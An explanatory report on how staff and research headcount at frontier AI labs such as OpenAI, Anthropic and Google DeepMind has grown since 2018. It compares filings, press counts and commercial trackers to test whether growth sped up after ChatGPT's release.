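# Growth of AI research headcount at frontier labs and in industry since 2018

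## What research headcount measures and how a change in its growth is found

AI research headcount is the number of people whose job is to develop or improve AI models. Interest centers on frontier labs, which are companies or divisions of companies that train some of the most capable models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that some of these firms have grown from small startups to thousands of full-time staff. It is much less clear how many of those people do research, how fast the number of researchers has grown since 2018, and whether that growth sped up after 2022.

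The question matters because AI models have been improving faster, and the cause remains uncertain. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three weighted towards programming and mathematics. A September 2026 update by Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and 6 for models without that training.

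Faster growth in the number of researchers could explain some of this, but so could other changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists computing power, better algorithms and data as three inputs to progress. For the largest models, the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers contribute mainly by improving algorithms, and even there Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat human labor as one input alongside the computing power that labs use for experiments and for running AI systems as research assistants. Epoch AI also points to several technical changes that arrived within the same few months of 2024, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. A hiring surge in 2023 might have produced those techniques, or a few people already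 at the labs might have developed them. Headcount figures can't show which happened, though the hiring explanation is much weaker if research staff did not grow faster after 2022.

### Four groups of people

Published figures on "AI researchers" or "AI talent" can refer to any of four groups.

The broadest count at the labs is total headcount, which includes everyone a company employs on a given date, including lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. It is the easiest figure to find because companies give it to journalists, but it covers different kinds of work at different labs. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, note that Google's existing sales organization handles the distribution of DeepMind's Gemini models, so a DeepMind total omits people whose counterparts at OpenAI are on OpenAI's payroll. They also found xAI advertising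 27 roles in human data work, such as labeling, which other labs tend to outsource.

Research staff at frontier labs are the subset of employees whose main work is to develop or improve AI models, including research engineers. The question is mainly about this group. Official statistics have drawn a similar line for years. Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, uses the definitions of the Frascati Manual, the international standard for counting research and development. The manual defines "researchers" as professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, products and methods, or who manage such projects. "R&D personnel" also includes the technicians, administrators and clerical staff who directly serve the research, but not canteen or security staff. The manual's users count both heads and full-time equivalents. An engineer who spends half the week on research is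 one head but half a full-time equivalent, so the two counts could differ quite a lot at a company where people move between research and product work.

Nobody outside the labs has a good series for this second group. Cunningham and colleagues warn that employee numbers may not track researcher numbers, and they ask labs to publish a breakdown by seniority and by researchers versus engineers. In the meantime, people use total headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the growth rate of all lab staff as the growth rate of research labor, the total human work that goes into AI research. This is a reasonable stopgap as long as the research share of staff holds steady. But that share seems to have fallen as the labs built up their sales teams, and when it falls, growth in total staff overstates growth in research staff.

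The third group is AI researchers in all of industry, which adds people at chip makers, banks, car companies and small startups, most of whom never work on a frontier model. Who belongs in this group is partly a matter of judgment. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, though deployment goes beyond research. Job titles are little help in deciding whom to count. *Technical Tiers in AI Talent*, from the European think tank interface, describes a software engineer who spends 80% of her time on machine learning while a colleague with the same title does only conventional programming.

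The last group is workers whose jobs merely mention AI. A count of job advertisements that ask for AI skills will include engineers who train models and, depending on the keywords, marketing managers who should know how to use a chatbot. CSET criticizes most existing methods for failing to distinguish people who build AI systems from people who adopt AI tools in other roles and people whose tasks AI may change. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses a definition that falls somewhere in between. Its "AI workforce" consists of workers with the skills to develop and maintain AI systems, whether or not they do so. It estimates their number by measuring the demand for AI skills within each occupation from online vacancies and applying it to employment figures. Growth in the number of workers whose jobs merely mention AI may be strong evidence of how AI spreads through the economy but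 almost no evidence of how many people are improving the models.

### Stocks and flows

The sources also differ in whether they measure a stock or a flow. A company's headcount is a stock, the number of people it employs on a given date. Hires, departures, new doctorates and job advertisements are flows, or signs of flows, over a period. A lab that hires 300 people in a year and loses 100 grows by 200, but a source that records only hires leaves out the 100 departures.

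Job advertisements are a less direct measure of headcount than hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that one listing for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet.

Flows can also mislead about whether growth is accelerating. If a lab of 1,000 people gains a net 500 every year, its staff grows by 50% in the first year, 33% in the second and 25% in the third. For the staff to keep growing at a constant percentage, net hiring has to rise by that same percentage every year. Steady percentage growth can therefore produce a steep climb in hiring, so a steep climb alone is not evidence that growth has sped up.

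### Growth factor and doubling time

The growth factor is the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year. With N1 people at the first date and N2 at the second,

growth factor = (N2 / N1)^(1/years)

where "years" is the time between the two dates. A lab that goes from 200 people to 1,800 in two years has multiplied its staff by nine, and its growth factor is the square root of nine, or 3x. The doubling time follows from it:

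doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

The doubling time is one year at a growth rate of 2x a year, about seven and a half months at 3x, and a little over two years at 1.4x. Economists often give the natural logarithm of the growth factor instead, measured in log points. Tadepalli's baseline of 0.86 log points a year is a growth factor of about 2.4x, or a doubling time of just under ten months.

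"Faster" growth has two meanings, and growth can speed up in one sense while slowing down in the other. Suppose a company starts with 100 people and grows as follows:

| End of year | Staff | People added | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | | |
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 3.0x | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 750 | 450 | 2.5x | 9.1 months |
| 3 | 1,500 | 750 | 2.0x | 12 months |
| 4 | 2,600 | 1,100 | 1.7x | 15 months |

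The company adds more people each year than it did the year before, so it is growing faster in absolute terms. But its percentage growth rate is falling the whole time, and its doubling time has roughly doubled.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. OpenAI added more people, 395 compared with Anthropic's 215, but Anthropic's staff grew by a larger factor, 3.5 compared with about 2.1.

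The following sections test proportional growth and also report absolute additions. A quantity that grows at a constant percentage rate gains more in absolute terms each year, so a test of absolute additions would show "acceleration" almost everywhere. Economic models that include research labor as an input also use its proportional growth rate. Absolute additions are useful for other questions, such as whether universities can supply enough people.

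### Why 2022 is the usual dividing line

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) dates the AI boom from that launch. The boom brought hundreds of millions of users, billions in revenue, and a rush of investment in which the chip maker Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. Money on that scale pays for staff, and Tadepalli also dates the rapid growth of lab staff from the release. The date is also convenient because eleven months of 2022 came before ChatGPT, so a staff figure from the end of that year can serve as both the end of the "before" period and the start of the "after" period.

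Still, when everyone uses the same date, they can credit it with changes that began earlier. This problem has already come up in research on whether ChatGPT reduced hiring in occupations whose tasks AI can do. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, likewise found that the relative fall in postings for exposed jobs started before the release, with no clear further break after 2022. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautions that even where outcomes diverge only after the release, other changes at the same time could be responsible. Rising interest rates in 2022 are an obvious candidate.

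Those studies concern workers whom AI might replace, not the people who build it, so their results don't carry over, but the same problem applies to research headcount. If a lab's staff began to multiply in 2021, its growth will look high both before and after a later cutoff date, and a simple before-and-after comparison will miss the real turning point. Headcount growth also need not change at the same time as test scores, because new researchers need time to produce anything. A change in headcount growth in 2023 would be compatible with a change in capability growth in 2024, but that would be only weak evidence that the two are related.

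### Why a change of trend is hard to establish

The arithmetic is easy. The trouble is the data that go into it.

Few staff figures are available for AI labs, and each has some error. If a company's headcount doubles every year and each published figure may be off by 10% in either direction, two figures a year apart could give an annual growth factor anywhere from about 1.6x to 2.4x. With figures four years apart, the range narrows to 1.9x to 2.1x. But testing for a change in 2022 requires splitting the data at that year, and for a young company the earlier period is very short, so its growth rate in that period is harder to estimate precisely.

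Estimates of headcount growth depend on the dates assigned to the counts as well as the counts themselves. OpenAI grew from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 late that year, a rate of 2.6x a year if the second figure is from November and 2.4x if it is from December. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an analysis of lab staff and funding published on LessWrong, used some estimates dated only to a month or a year, and the choice of day could change the growth rate by 0.4x a year. The choice of source also affected the results. Estimates drawn mostly from market research firms gave growth of 2.0x a year for OpenAI and 2.4x for Anthropic, while Epoch AI's figures, which rely more on press reports, gave 1.7x for OpenAI and 3x for Anthropic. Switching sources partway through a series could therefore be enough to make growth appear to accelerate modestly, say from 1.7x to 2.0x a year.

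Comparing growth rates before and after ChatGPT is biased towards finding a slowdown in companies that started small. A startup that goes from 10 people to 40 grows 4x with only thirty hires, and no company keeps up that rate for long. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its whole record before ChatGPT comes from this early phase. Its growth rate could therefore show a slowdown even if the boom made it hire faster than it otherwise would have.

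Pooled headcount, which combines the staff of several companies into one series, partly solves this problem because the larger firms steady the total. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic grew from 460 people to 1,070 over 2023, a factor of 2.3x, which is much closer to OpenAI's rate than to Anthropic's. But the total jumps whenever a company enters the pool. If the first available figure for a new lab is 200 people, the series gains 200 that year, even though some of them may have worked at another lab in the pool the year before.

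Epoch AI's work on capabilities gives some idea of how much data is needed to identify a change in growth with confidence. Its estimate of the April 2024 break was based on 17 record-setting models over four years. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one where two joined straight lines fit the data best. Two lines fit better than one, but the 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3x to 3.1x for the size of the speed-up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, tested a similar method on simulated data that contained no acceleration. The method still detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions.

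Fixing the date at late 2022 in advance greatly reduces the risk of finding a false change in growth, since a search across thousands of dates will usually turn up an apparent change somewhere. It doesn't solve the shortage of headcount figures. For Meta's AI division, xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found too few figures to estimate any trend, let alone a change in one.

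## Staff numbers in company filings and accounts

Company filings are the most reliable source of staff numbers, because a company that misstates facts in a prospectus or annual accounts can face lawsuits or prosecution. But companies mostly file what the law requires for a particular legal entity, and the requirements differ between labs. Anthropic published a headcount when it registered shares for public sale. Google DeepMind's British company files annual accounts that include staff costs but no headcount. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with public tax returns, then moved most of its staff into a private company that discloses much less.

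### Anthropic's prospectus

A US company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, before selling shares to the public. The most useful one for this subject is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 and followed a week later by *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the filing's staff figures as roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026.

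Those dates are 21 months apart, or 1.75 years, so

growth factor = (5,300 / 940)^(1/1.75) ≈ 2.7x

which is a doubling time of a little over eight months. Rounding hardly affects the result. If the true numbers were 945 and 5,250, or 935 and 5,350, the growth factor would still round to 2.7x. That is much tighter than the earlier estimates for Anthropic, which ranged from 2.4x to 3x a year.

Two counts show the average growth between them but not its timing. Anthropic added about 4,360 people over the period, and it could have hired most of them in 2026 or spread the hiring more evenly. Its proportional growth seems to have slowed from the 3.5x that press counts imply for 2023, even though the number of people it added per year rose from about 200 to about 2,500.

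Both counts cover the whole company. SEC rules require companies to disclose how many people they employ where that matters to investors, but not to break the number down by function. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, so the company presumably hired many people to sell and support its products. The 2.7x figure is therefore reliable for total headcount but only a rough guide to research staff.

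### Why personnel costs are a poor substitute

Staff spending is a possible but uncertain substitute for headcount when a company doesn't report one. Anthropic's filing includes both, so the two can be compared. According to EconoTimes, the company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, which implies about $538 million in the first half of 2025.

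| Measure at Anthropic | Growth over a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 14.0x |
| Personnel expenses, same periods | 5.9x |
| Headcount, average rate from end of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7x |

Anthropic's staff was doubling every eight months, but its personnel expenses were doubling about every five, so using expenses to measure staff would overstate headcount growth.

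Anthropic linked the rise to headcount growth, which added to both stock awards (up $1.9 billion) and cash pay (up $510 million). Hiring can't explain all of it. Even if Anthropic had employed only 940 people throughout the first half of 2025 and 5,300 throughout the first half of 2026, its staff would have grown 5.6x, less than the 5.9x growth in cost. The real increase in staff must have been much smaller. If headcount grew at a steady rate between the two published dates, average headcount rose from about 1,200 to about 3,300 between those periods, and annualized cost per employee rose from about $0.9 million to $1.9 million. On that assumption, the extra people would have added about $900 million at 2025 rates, roughly a third of the total increase, and the rest would have come from a higher cost per person.

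Stock awards account for nearly three quarters of the increase. A company generally values an award at the share price on the day it grants the shares, then spreads the cost over the years in which the employee earns them. If the share price triples, a new engineer who receives the same number of shares as last year's recruit costs three times as much in stock. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a separate loss of about $80 billion to Anthropic's rising share price, which forced the company to revalue its notes, a form of debt.

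Cash pay is probably a better guide to headcount. If about $300 million of the $538 million in early 2025 was cash, adding $510 million would make cash pay 2.7 times as large, the same growth as headcount. But that split is a guess, and cash pay can also rise without new hires when labs bid up salaries for the same few researchers.

A company's personnel costs can also fall while its staff grows, if its share price drops or it grants fewer shares. Costs can therefore exaggerate staff growth when the stock market booms and hide it when the market falls. This complicates comparisons around 2022, because technology shares fell heavily that year and recovered strongly in 2023.

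Cost per head also varies widely between labs, so a figure taken from one may be several times too high or too low for another. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards.

### DeepMind's UK accounts

DeepMind has the longest run of accounts of any frontier lab. Google bought the London company in 2014 but kept it as a separate legal entity, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which files annual accounts with Companies House, the UK business registry. British law normally requires a company to publish the average number of people it employed during the year. DeepMind Technologies gives no such number, apparently because it formally employs no one. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 says that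 other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, directly employ the workforce. Those companies charge DeepMind for the staff. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no average number of employees in any of the accounts from 2019 to 2024.

Staff costs for 2016 to 2020 come from press reports on DeepMind's accounts. eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018) gives the wage bill for 2016 and 2017, including pensions and travel. The 2018 figure is from Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, the 2019 figure from The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* and the 2020 figure from Analytics India Magazine. The 2021 and 2022 figures are from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), and the 2023 figure is from its *Directors' Report and Financial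 Statements* (2024).

| Year | Staff costs, £ million | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 105 | |
| 2017 | 200 | 1.90 |
| 2018 | 398 | 1.99 |
| 2019 | 468 | 1.18 |
| 2020 | 473 | 1.01 |
| 2021 | 969 | 2.05 |
| 2022 | 595 | 0.61 |
| 2023 | 826 | 1.39 |
| 2024 | 1,012 | 1.22 |

DeepMind's staff costs doubled in 2021 and then fell by 39% in 2022, a pattern that changes in headcount alone could not plausibly explain. DeepMind did not attribute the fall to departures. The directors explained the lower expenses in 2022 by a reduction in staff costs "including stock based compensation and other related charges". Some hiring may also have taken place in 2020 even though costs were flat, because the total includes travel, which largely stopped in the pandemic.

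Staff costs swung so much in 2021 and 2022 that whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed depends on which year is used to divide the period. With 2022 as the dividing year, costs grew 1.11x a year from 2018 to 2022 and 1.30x a year from 2022 to 2024, so growth appears to have sped up. With 2021 as the dividing year, costs grew 1.35x a year from 2018 to 2021 and only 1.01x a year from 2021 to 2024, so growth appears to have almost stopped. The series is therefore no evidence either way about a change in the number of people.

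#### One legal entity inside a large group

Even if the cost per person were stable, changes in staff costs might not reflect changes in headcount, because the accounts cover one company within Alphabet, and Alphabet decides which costs that company bears. Staff costs would fall if Alphabet moved a team from DeepMind Technologies to another subsidiary, even if nobody left the group, and would rise without any hiring if Alphabet charged DeepMind for more people at Google.

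Charges within the group vary a lot. In 2024 DeepMind's staff costs rose by £186 million, yet its total administrative expenses fell by £277 million. The directors attributed the fall to lower charges from other Alphabet companies. Expenses other than staff costs dropped from about £565 million to about £102 million. The lab's real activity is unlikely to have changed that much, so the drop probably has more to do with how Alphabet divides its bills. Staff costs also reach DeepMind as charges from the group, so a similar change could affect them.

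The accounts also omit an unknown share of Google DeepMind. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which greatly enlarged the lab. DeepMind reported that the merger had no impact on the UK company's operations, and the company has no branches abroad. Its accounts therefore do not reflect that growth.

DeepMind's revenue is also a poor guide to its size. It earns money by selling research and development services to the rest of Alphabet at a price that includes a profit margin. According to Bloomberg, revenue was £102.8 million in 2018, far below staff costs alone, and the company lost £470 million. By 2024 revenue had reached £1,325 million and the company was profitable. Much of that change must reflect what Alphabet chose to pay for research, since staff costs rose only about two and a half times.

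FutureSearch's central forecast was that DeepMind's average UK headcount in 2027 would be 109% of the 2025 figure, with an 80% chance of falling between 89% and 137%. It attributed the width of that range mainly to uncertainty about which legal entity would report the staff, and much less to uncertainty about hiring. A different entity, such as Google UK Limited, might report the number, and a change in how it counts DeepMind's staff could shift the total by more than 10% at once.

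#### Converting pounds into people

Dividing staff costs by a plausible cost per person gives only a rough estimate of headcount. The Standard put DeepMind's staff at around 1,000 worldwide in late 2020. Dividing DeepMind's 2019 staff costs of £468 million by that number gives about £470,000 per person, although the dates don't match and the UK company may not have employed all of those people. At that rate, the £1,012 million in staff costs for 2024 would pay for about 2,200 people. At OpenAI's UK rate of £2.3 million per person, it would pay for only about 430. FutureSearch estimates DeepMind's UK workforce at 1,000 to 2,000.

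DeepMind Technologies leaves sales to the rest of Google, so it is closer to a pure research organization than Anthropic or OpenAI. A published headcount for the company, going back to 2018 on a constant definition, would be among the best evidence available on the growth of AI research staff.

### OpenAI's tax returns and British subsidiary

OpenAI started in late 2015 as a nonprofit, and US nonprofits must publish an annual tax return, Form 990, that includes the number of people they employed. OpenAI's return for 2016 listed 52 employees. This figure includes everyone on the payroll at any point in the calendar year, even those who left, so it can overstate the number at year-end.

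Headcount in these returns is a better measure of research effort than in later figures, because OpenAI had no commercial product before 2020 and nearly everyone on its payroll either did research or supported it. The returns stop being useful after 2018, because OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 and moved most of its staff there. Later returns for the nonprofit leave out most of the people who build the models, so they show a collapse in staff when the organization was growing.

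The British accounts give an average of 110 people in 2025, but this covers only OpenAI's UK arm, a small part of the company. The accounts also cannot show what happened before ChatGPT, because OpenAI opened its London office in 2023. Growth in the UK figure would reflect OpenAI's decisions about where to put people as much as how many to hire, since a lab could double its London office by moving staff from San Francisco.

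The British figure is also an average over the year, whereas the Anthropic figures are counts on single dates. If a company's staff doubles steadily over a year, the average is only about 72% of the year-end number. Comparing one year's average with the next gives the right growth factor if growth is steady, but treating a 2025 average and a year-end 2026 count from another source as one year apart would make growth look faster than it was.

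OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. This lets it discuss its draft prospectus with the SEC before investors can read it, but it must publish the prospectus before it starts marketing the shares. The public version would probably give OpenAI's first official headcount since the nonprofit's tax returns. If it resembles Anthropic's, it may give staff numbers for only the last year or two, which would show OpenAI's current size but not its growth before 2022.

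### How far back the filings go

| Filing | Number of people | Staff costs | Reaches back before 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prospectus | End of 2024 and September 2026 | Half-years 2025 and 2026 | No |
| DeepMind's UK accounts | None in 2019–2024 | 2016–2024 | Yes, for costs only |
| OpenAI's nonprofit returns | Useful for 2016–2018 | 2016–2018 | Yes, but useful only to 2018 |
| OpenAI's UK accounts | Average of 110 in 2025 | 2025 | No |

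None of these filings gives a lab's headcount both before and after 2022. OpenAI's returns stop being useful four years before ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic's two counts both date from well after it. Only DeepMind's accounts cover both periods, and they give financial figures rather than headcount.

OpenAI's 52 people in 2016 and Anthropic's 5,300 in 2026 do not form a single growth curve, because they describe two different companies at different stages of growth. Anthropic's growth rate of 2.7x a year cannot show an acceleration without a rate from before 2022 to compare it with.

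The filings are more useful for checking other sources. For example, if a press report or staff database gives Anthropic a headcount far from 940 at the end of 2024, that figure is either wrong or based on a different definition. The source's figures for earlier years, for which no filings exist, then deserve less trust.

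## Staff numbers in press reports and databases, and growth before and after 2022

Press reports and staff databases are less reliable than filings, but a comparison of growth before and after 2022 has to rely on them because they cover the years on both sides of ChatGPT's release. A journalist may get a figure from one unnamed employee, and a database figure may be an estimate based on LinkedIn profiles. For OpenAI, figures from the two kinds of source have differed by about a factor of two since the end of 2023.

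### How the databases count staff

Epoch AI keeps a free database of the main AI companies. Epoch AI takes staff numbers from company statements and established news outlets, and avoids proprietary databases so that anyone can check where a number came from. It aims to count full-time, permanent employees, not part-time contractors such as data labelers. For a company like Google, where most employees don't work on AI, it counts the main AI division. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may not measure staff consistently, and that some people who work on AI are outside the AI division.

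Epoch AI's database is small, with 51 staff records across 11 companies, or fewer than five per company on average. At its launch in September 2025, it had 40 records across seven companies. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) sorts the records into four types: the full company, the full AI division, a single division or role, and contractors. Anyone using the data has to keep these types separate, because comparing one division in 2023 with the whole company in 2025 would greatly overstate growth.

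Each record also has a confidence rating. "Confident" means a specific figure from an official or primary source, such as the 52 people on OpenAI's 2016 tax return. "Likely" covers credible news reports that rely on insiders, and "Uncertain" covers weaker sources. The ratings apply to single figures, but a growth rate is calculated from two, so it can be wrong even if one of them is rated "Confident."

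Another weakness, Epoch AI warns, is that a staff count in the news may have been obtained months before publication. At a lab that grows 2.2x a year, a figure that is six months old is about a third too low. This distorts the estimated growth rate when some reports are more out of date than others. If every report were six months old, the rate would still be right, because both ends of the period would shift together.

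Some figures for "current" staff are also projections. To calculate revenue per employee, Epoch AI assumed that staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. The assumption is sensible for that calculation, but the resulting headcounts aren't evidence that growth continued.

Commercial trackers such as PitchBook, RocketReach and LeadIQ sell estimates of staff numbers for a wide range of companies. They don't always publish their methods, which can include scraping LinkedIn profiles, surveying companies and collecting news reports. Their main advantage is that they provide estimates regularly, including several series for OpenAI that go back as far as 2015. The press tends to print a number when something else has made the company newsworthy. For example, OpenAI's headcount of 770 became widely known in November 2023 because more than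 700 of those employees had threatened to leave during a fight over the chief executive's job. Trackers are therefore useful to researchers who need a continuous series, and one panel study of research labor relies on PitchBook.

Headcounts based on online profiles miss employees who have no profile. They can also include contractors who name the lab as their employer and former employees who take months to update their pages. A lab that suddenly becomes famous probably attracts more doubtful profiles than an obscure one. If so, the error would grow with the company, and the tracker would exaggerate its growth.

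### Counts for each lab

The best press figures from just after ChatGPT's release are the ones that The Information published in late 2023. They cover four companies:

| Company | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 3.5 |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | 1.8 |
| Synthesia | 139 | 300 | 2.2 |

Cohere develops language models, mainly for businesses, and Synthesia makes software for creating videos. All four companies roughly doubled their staff or grew even more, so the hiring boom of 2023 extended beyond the two most famous labs. But the figures come from an article about a hiring boom, which is unlikely to feature companies that didn't grow.

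The most recent count for OpenAI dates from March 2026. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The newspaper attributed both numbers to two unnamed people with direct knowledge. Reaching the target would mean adding 3,500 people in a little over nine months, compared with about 4,100 in the previous three years, but the implied growth rate of about 2.1x a year is close to the 2.2x that OpenAI had averaged since February 2023. According to the report, most of the new staff would go into product development, engineering, research and sales.

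Anthropic's prospectus lists 5,300 people for September 2026. Before the prospectus was published, Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) had put the company's headcount at roughly 5,000 in June, which looks high. If Anthropic grew at a steady rate between the two dates in the prospectus, it had about 3,800 people at the start of June. If it had 5,000, it added only 300 in the next four months, which would mean that growth suddenly almost stopped after staff had been doubling every eight months.

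The LessWrong analysis of lab staff and funding put Google DeepMind at about 6,700 people in September 2025. AI Spectrum India gives 6,000 in an undated ranking of AI companies by revenue per employee. The ranking lists OpenAI at 3,000 and Anthropic at 1,300, which would fit some point in 2025, so the two DeepMind figures may be only a few months apart. The ranking is a weak source, though, because it supposedly draws on public financial statements, and several of the companies in it had not published any.

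Figures for the other labs are less reliable. AI Spectrum India lists xAI at 900, but xAI merged with the social media company X in March 2025. A count of the combined firm would include X's staff, and a count of xAI alone depends on whether data labelers are employees or contractors. Meta's AI teams, like DeepMind, are part of a far larger company and are no easier to count separately. The LessWrong analysis found no recent estimate for Meta's AI division or xAI as large as its figure of about 2,300 for Anthropic.

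The same ranking lists DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, with 160 people. If that is roughly right, a lab can train models near the frontier with a small fraction of OpenAI's staff, which is a reason to be cautious about using headcount to measure research effort. DeepSeek's growth can't be calculated from this figure because there is no earlier count to compare it with. Epoch AI's database did not include Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, because too little information was available.

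### Which kind of source came closer

The LessWrong analysis, published in September 2025, fitted one growth rate to each lab's whole history, using data mostly from commercial trackers. Epoch AI released its database soon afterwards, and the author repeated the calculation with its press-based figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Lab | Mostly trackers | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0x | 1.7x |
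| Anthropic | 2.4x | 3.0x |
| Google DeepMind | 1.4x | |

Trackers show faster growth than press reports for OpenAI but slower growth for Anthropic, because their counts differed at different times. For OpenAI, tracker and press counts were similar until the end of 2023, after which the tracker counts were about twice as high. For Anthropic, the tracker counts started out higher and the press counts gradually caught up.

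For OpenAI, the press figures look much more credible. The trackers put the company at about 7,400 people in September 2025, but six months later the Financial Times reported 4,500. If both were right, OpenAI would have lost 2,900 people, nearly 40% of its staff, during a hiring drive. Outdated press figures can't explain the difference either. With headcount growing 2.2x a year, a press count would have to be more than ten months old to be half the true number, and every press count would have to be equally out of date. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also cautioned against the higher numbers.

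The choice of source greatly changes the estimated growth rate after 2023. Both kinds of source roughly agreed on a starting headcount of 770. From that base, the trackers' 7,400 implies growth of about 3.5x a year, while the Financial Times figure implies about 2.1x. A study that used tracker data for OpenAI would find a very sharp acceleration, much of it due to an error in the count.

Anthropic is a better test because the prospectus includes independent headcount figures. The LessWrong analysis projected each trend to July 2027, reaching 11,000 people with the tracker data and 14,000 with Epoch AI's. Tracing the two trends back gives the headcount that each implies on the prospectus dates.

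| Date | Tracker trend | Press trend | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1,230 | 900 | 940 |
| September 2026 | 5,700 | 6,100 | 5,300 |

At the end of 2024, the trend from press reports was within 5% of the true number, while the trend from trackers was about 30% too high. By September 2026 both were too high, and the tracker trend was somewhat closer. But by then both trends had been extrapolated a year past their last data, so the second row mainly tests whether growth continued at the old rate. The press did clearly better in the first row, which is a fairer test of the counts themselves.

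The prospectus implies that staff grew 2.7x a year, almost exactly midway between the trackers' 2.4x and the press's 3.0x, so it doesn't favor either source on the growth rate. Other figures in the filing allow a rough check. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that the company's annual revenue per employee rose about 4.7 times over twelve months, from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. If revenue over the full twelve months rose by a similar factor, staff must have roughly tripled. The periods may not match exactly, but this result is consistent with both the prospectus and the press rate.

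Press counts are therefore the better choice for OpenAI and probably for Anthropic. There is no way to tell whether they are better for DeepMind, because half of the LessWrong analysis's data points for that lab came from a single source, and DeepMind's own accounts contain no headcount to compare them with.

#### What one growth rate can hide

The growth rates in the LessWrong analysis cannot show whether growth sped up after 2022, because each is the slope of a single line through a lab's whole history.

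OpenAI's staff counts suggest that its growth was slow at first and then sped up. A line that rises at the fitted rate of 2.0x a year and reaches 7,400 in September 2025 passes through about 18 people at the end of 2016 and about 2,100 in November 2023. The actual counts were 52 and 770, so OpenAI was well above the line at the start and well below it seven years later.

Spending figures support the lower count around 2022. Epoch AI quotes a press report that OpenAI expected to spend $89.31 million on staff that year, which is about $240,000 each for the 375 people counted in February 2023. The line would give about 1,100 people at the end of 2022, or about $80,000 each, far too little for engineers and researchers in San Francisco.

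### Growth before and after 2022

The table below uses press counts and filings where they exist, and estimates for two numbers. The first is OpenAI's headcount at the end of 2024. Steady growth between the press counts of November 2023 and March 2026 gives about 1,800, and the press trend gives about 2,000, so the table uses 1,900. The second is the combined headcount for March 2026, which adds OpenAI's 4,500 to an estimated 3,100 for Anthropic, based on steady growth between the two dates in the prospectus.

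| Lab and period | Start | End | People added | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2016 to February 2023 | 52 | 375 | 323 | 1.4x |
| OpenAI, February 2023 to end of 2024 | 375 | 1,900 (est.) | 1,525 | 2.4x |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 to March 2026 | 1,900 (est.) | 4,500 | 2,600 | 2.0x |
| Anthropic, January 2023 to end of 2024 | 85 | 940 | 855 | 3.3x |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 | 5,300 | 4,360 | 2.7x |
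| Google DeepMind, late 2020 to September 2025 | 1,000 | 6,700 | 5,700 | 1.5x |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2016 to early 2023 | 52 | 460 | 408 | 1.4x |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2023 to end of 2024 | 460 | 2,840 (est.) | 2,380 | 2.6x |
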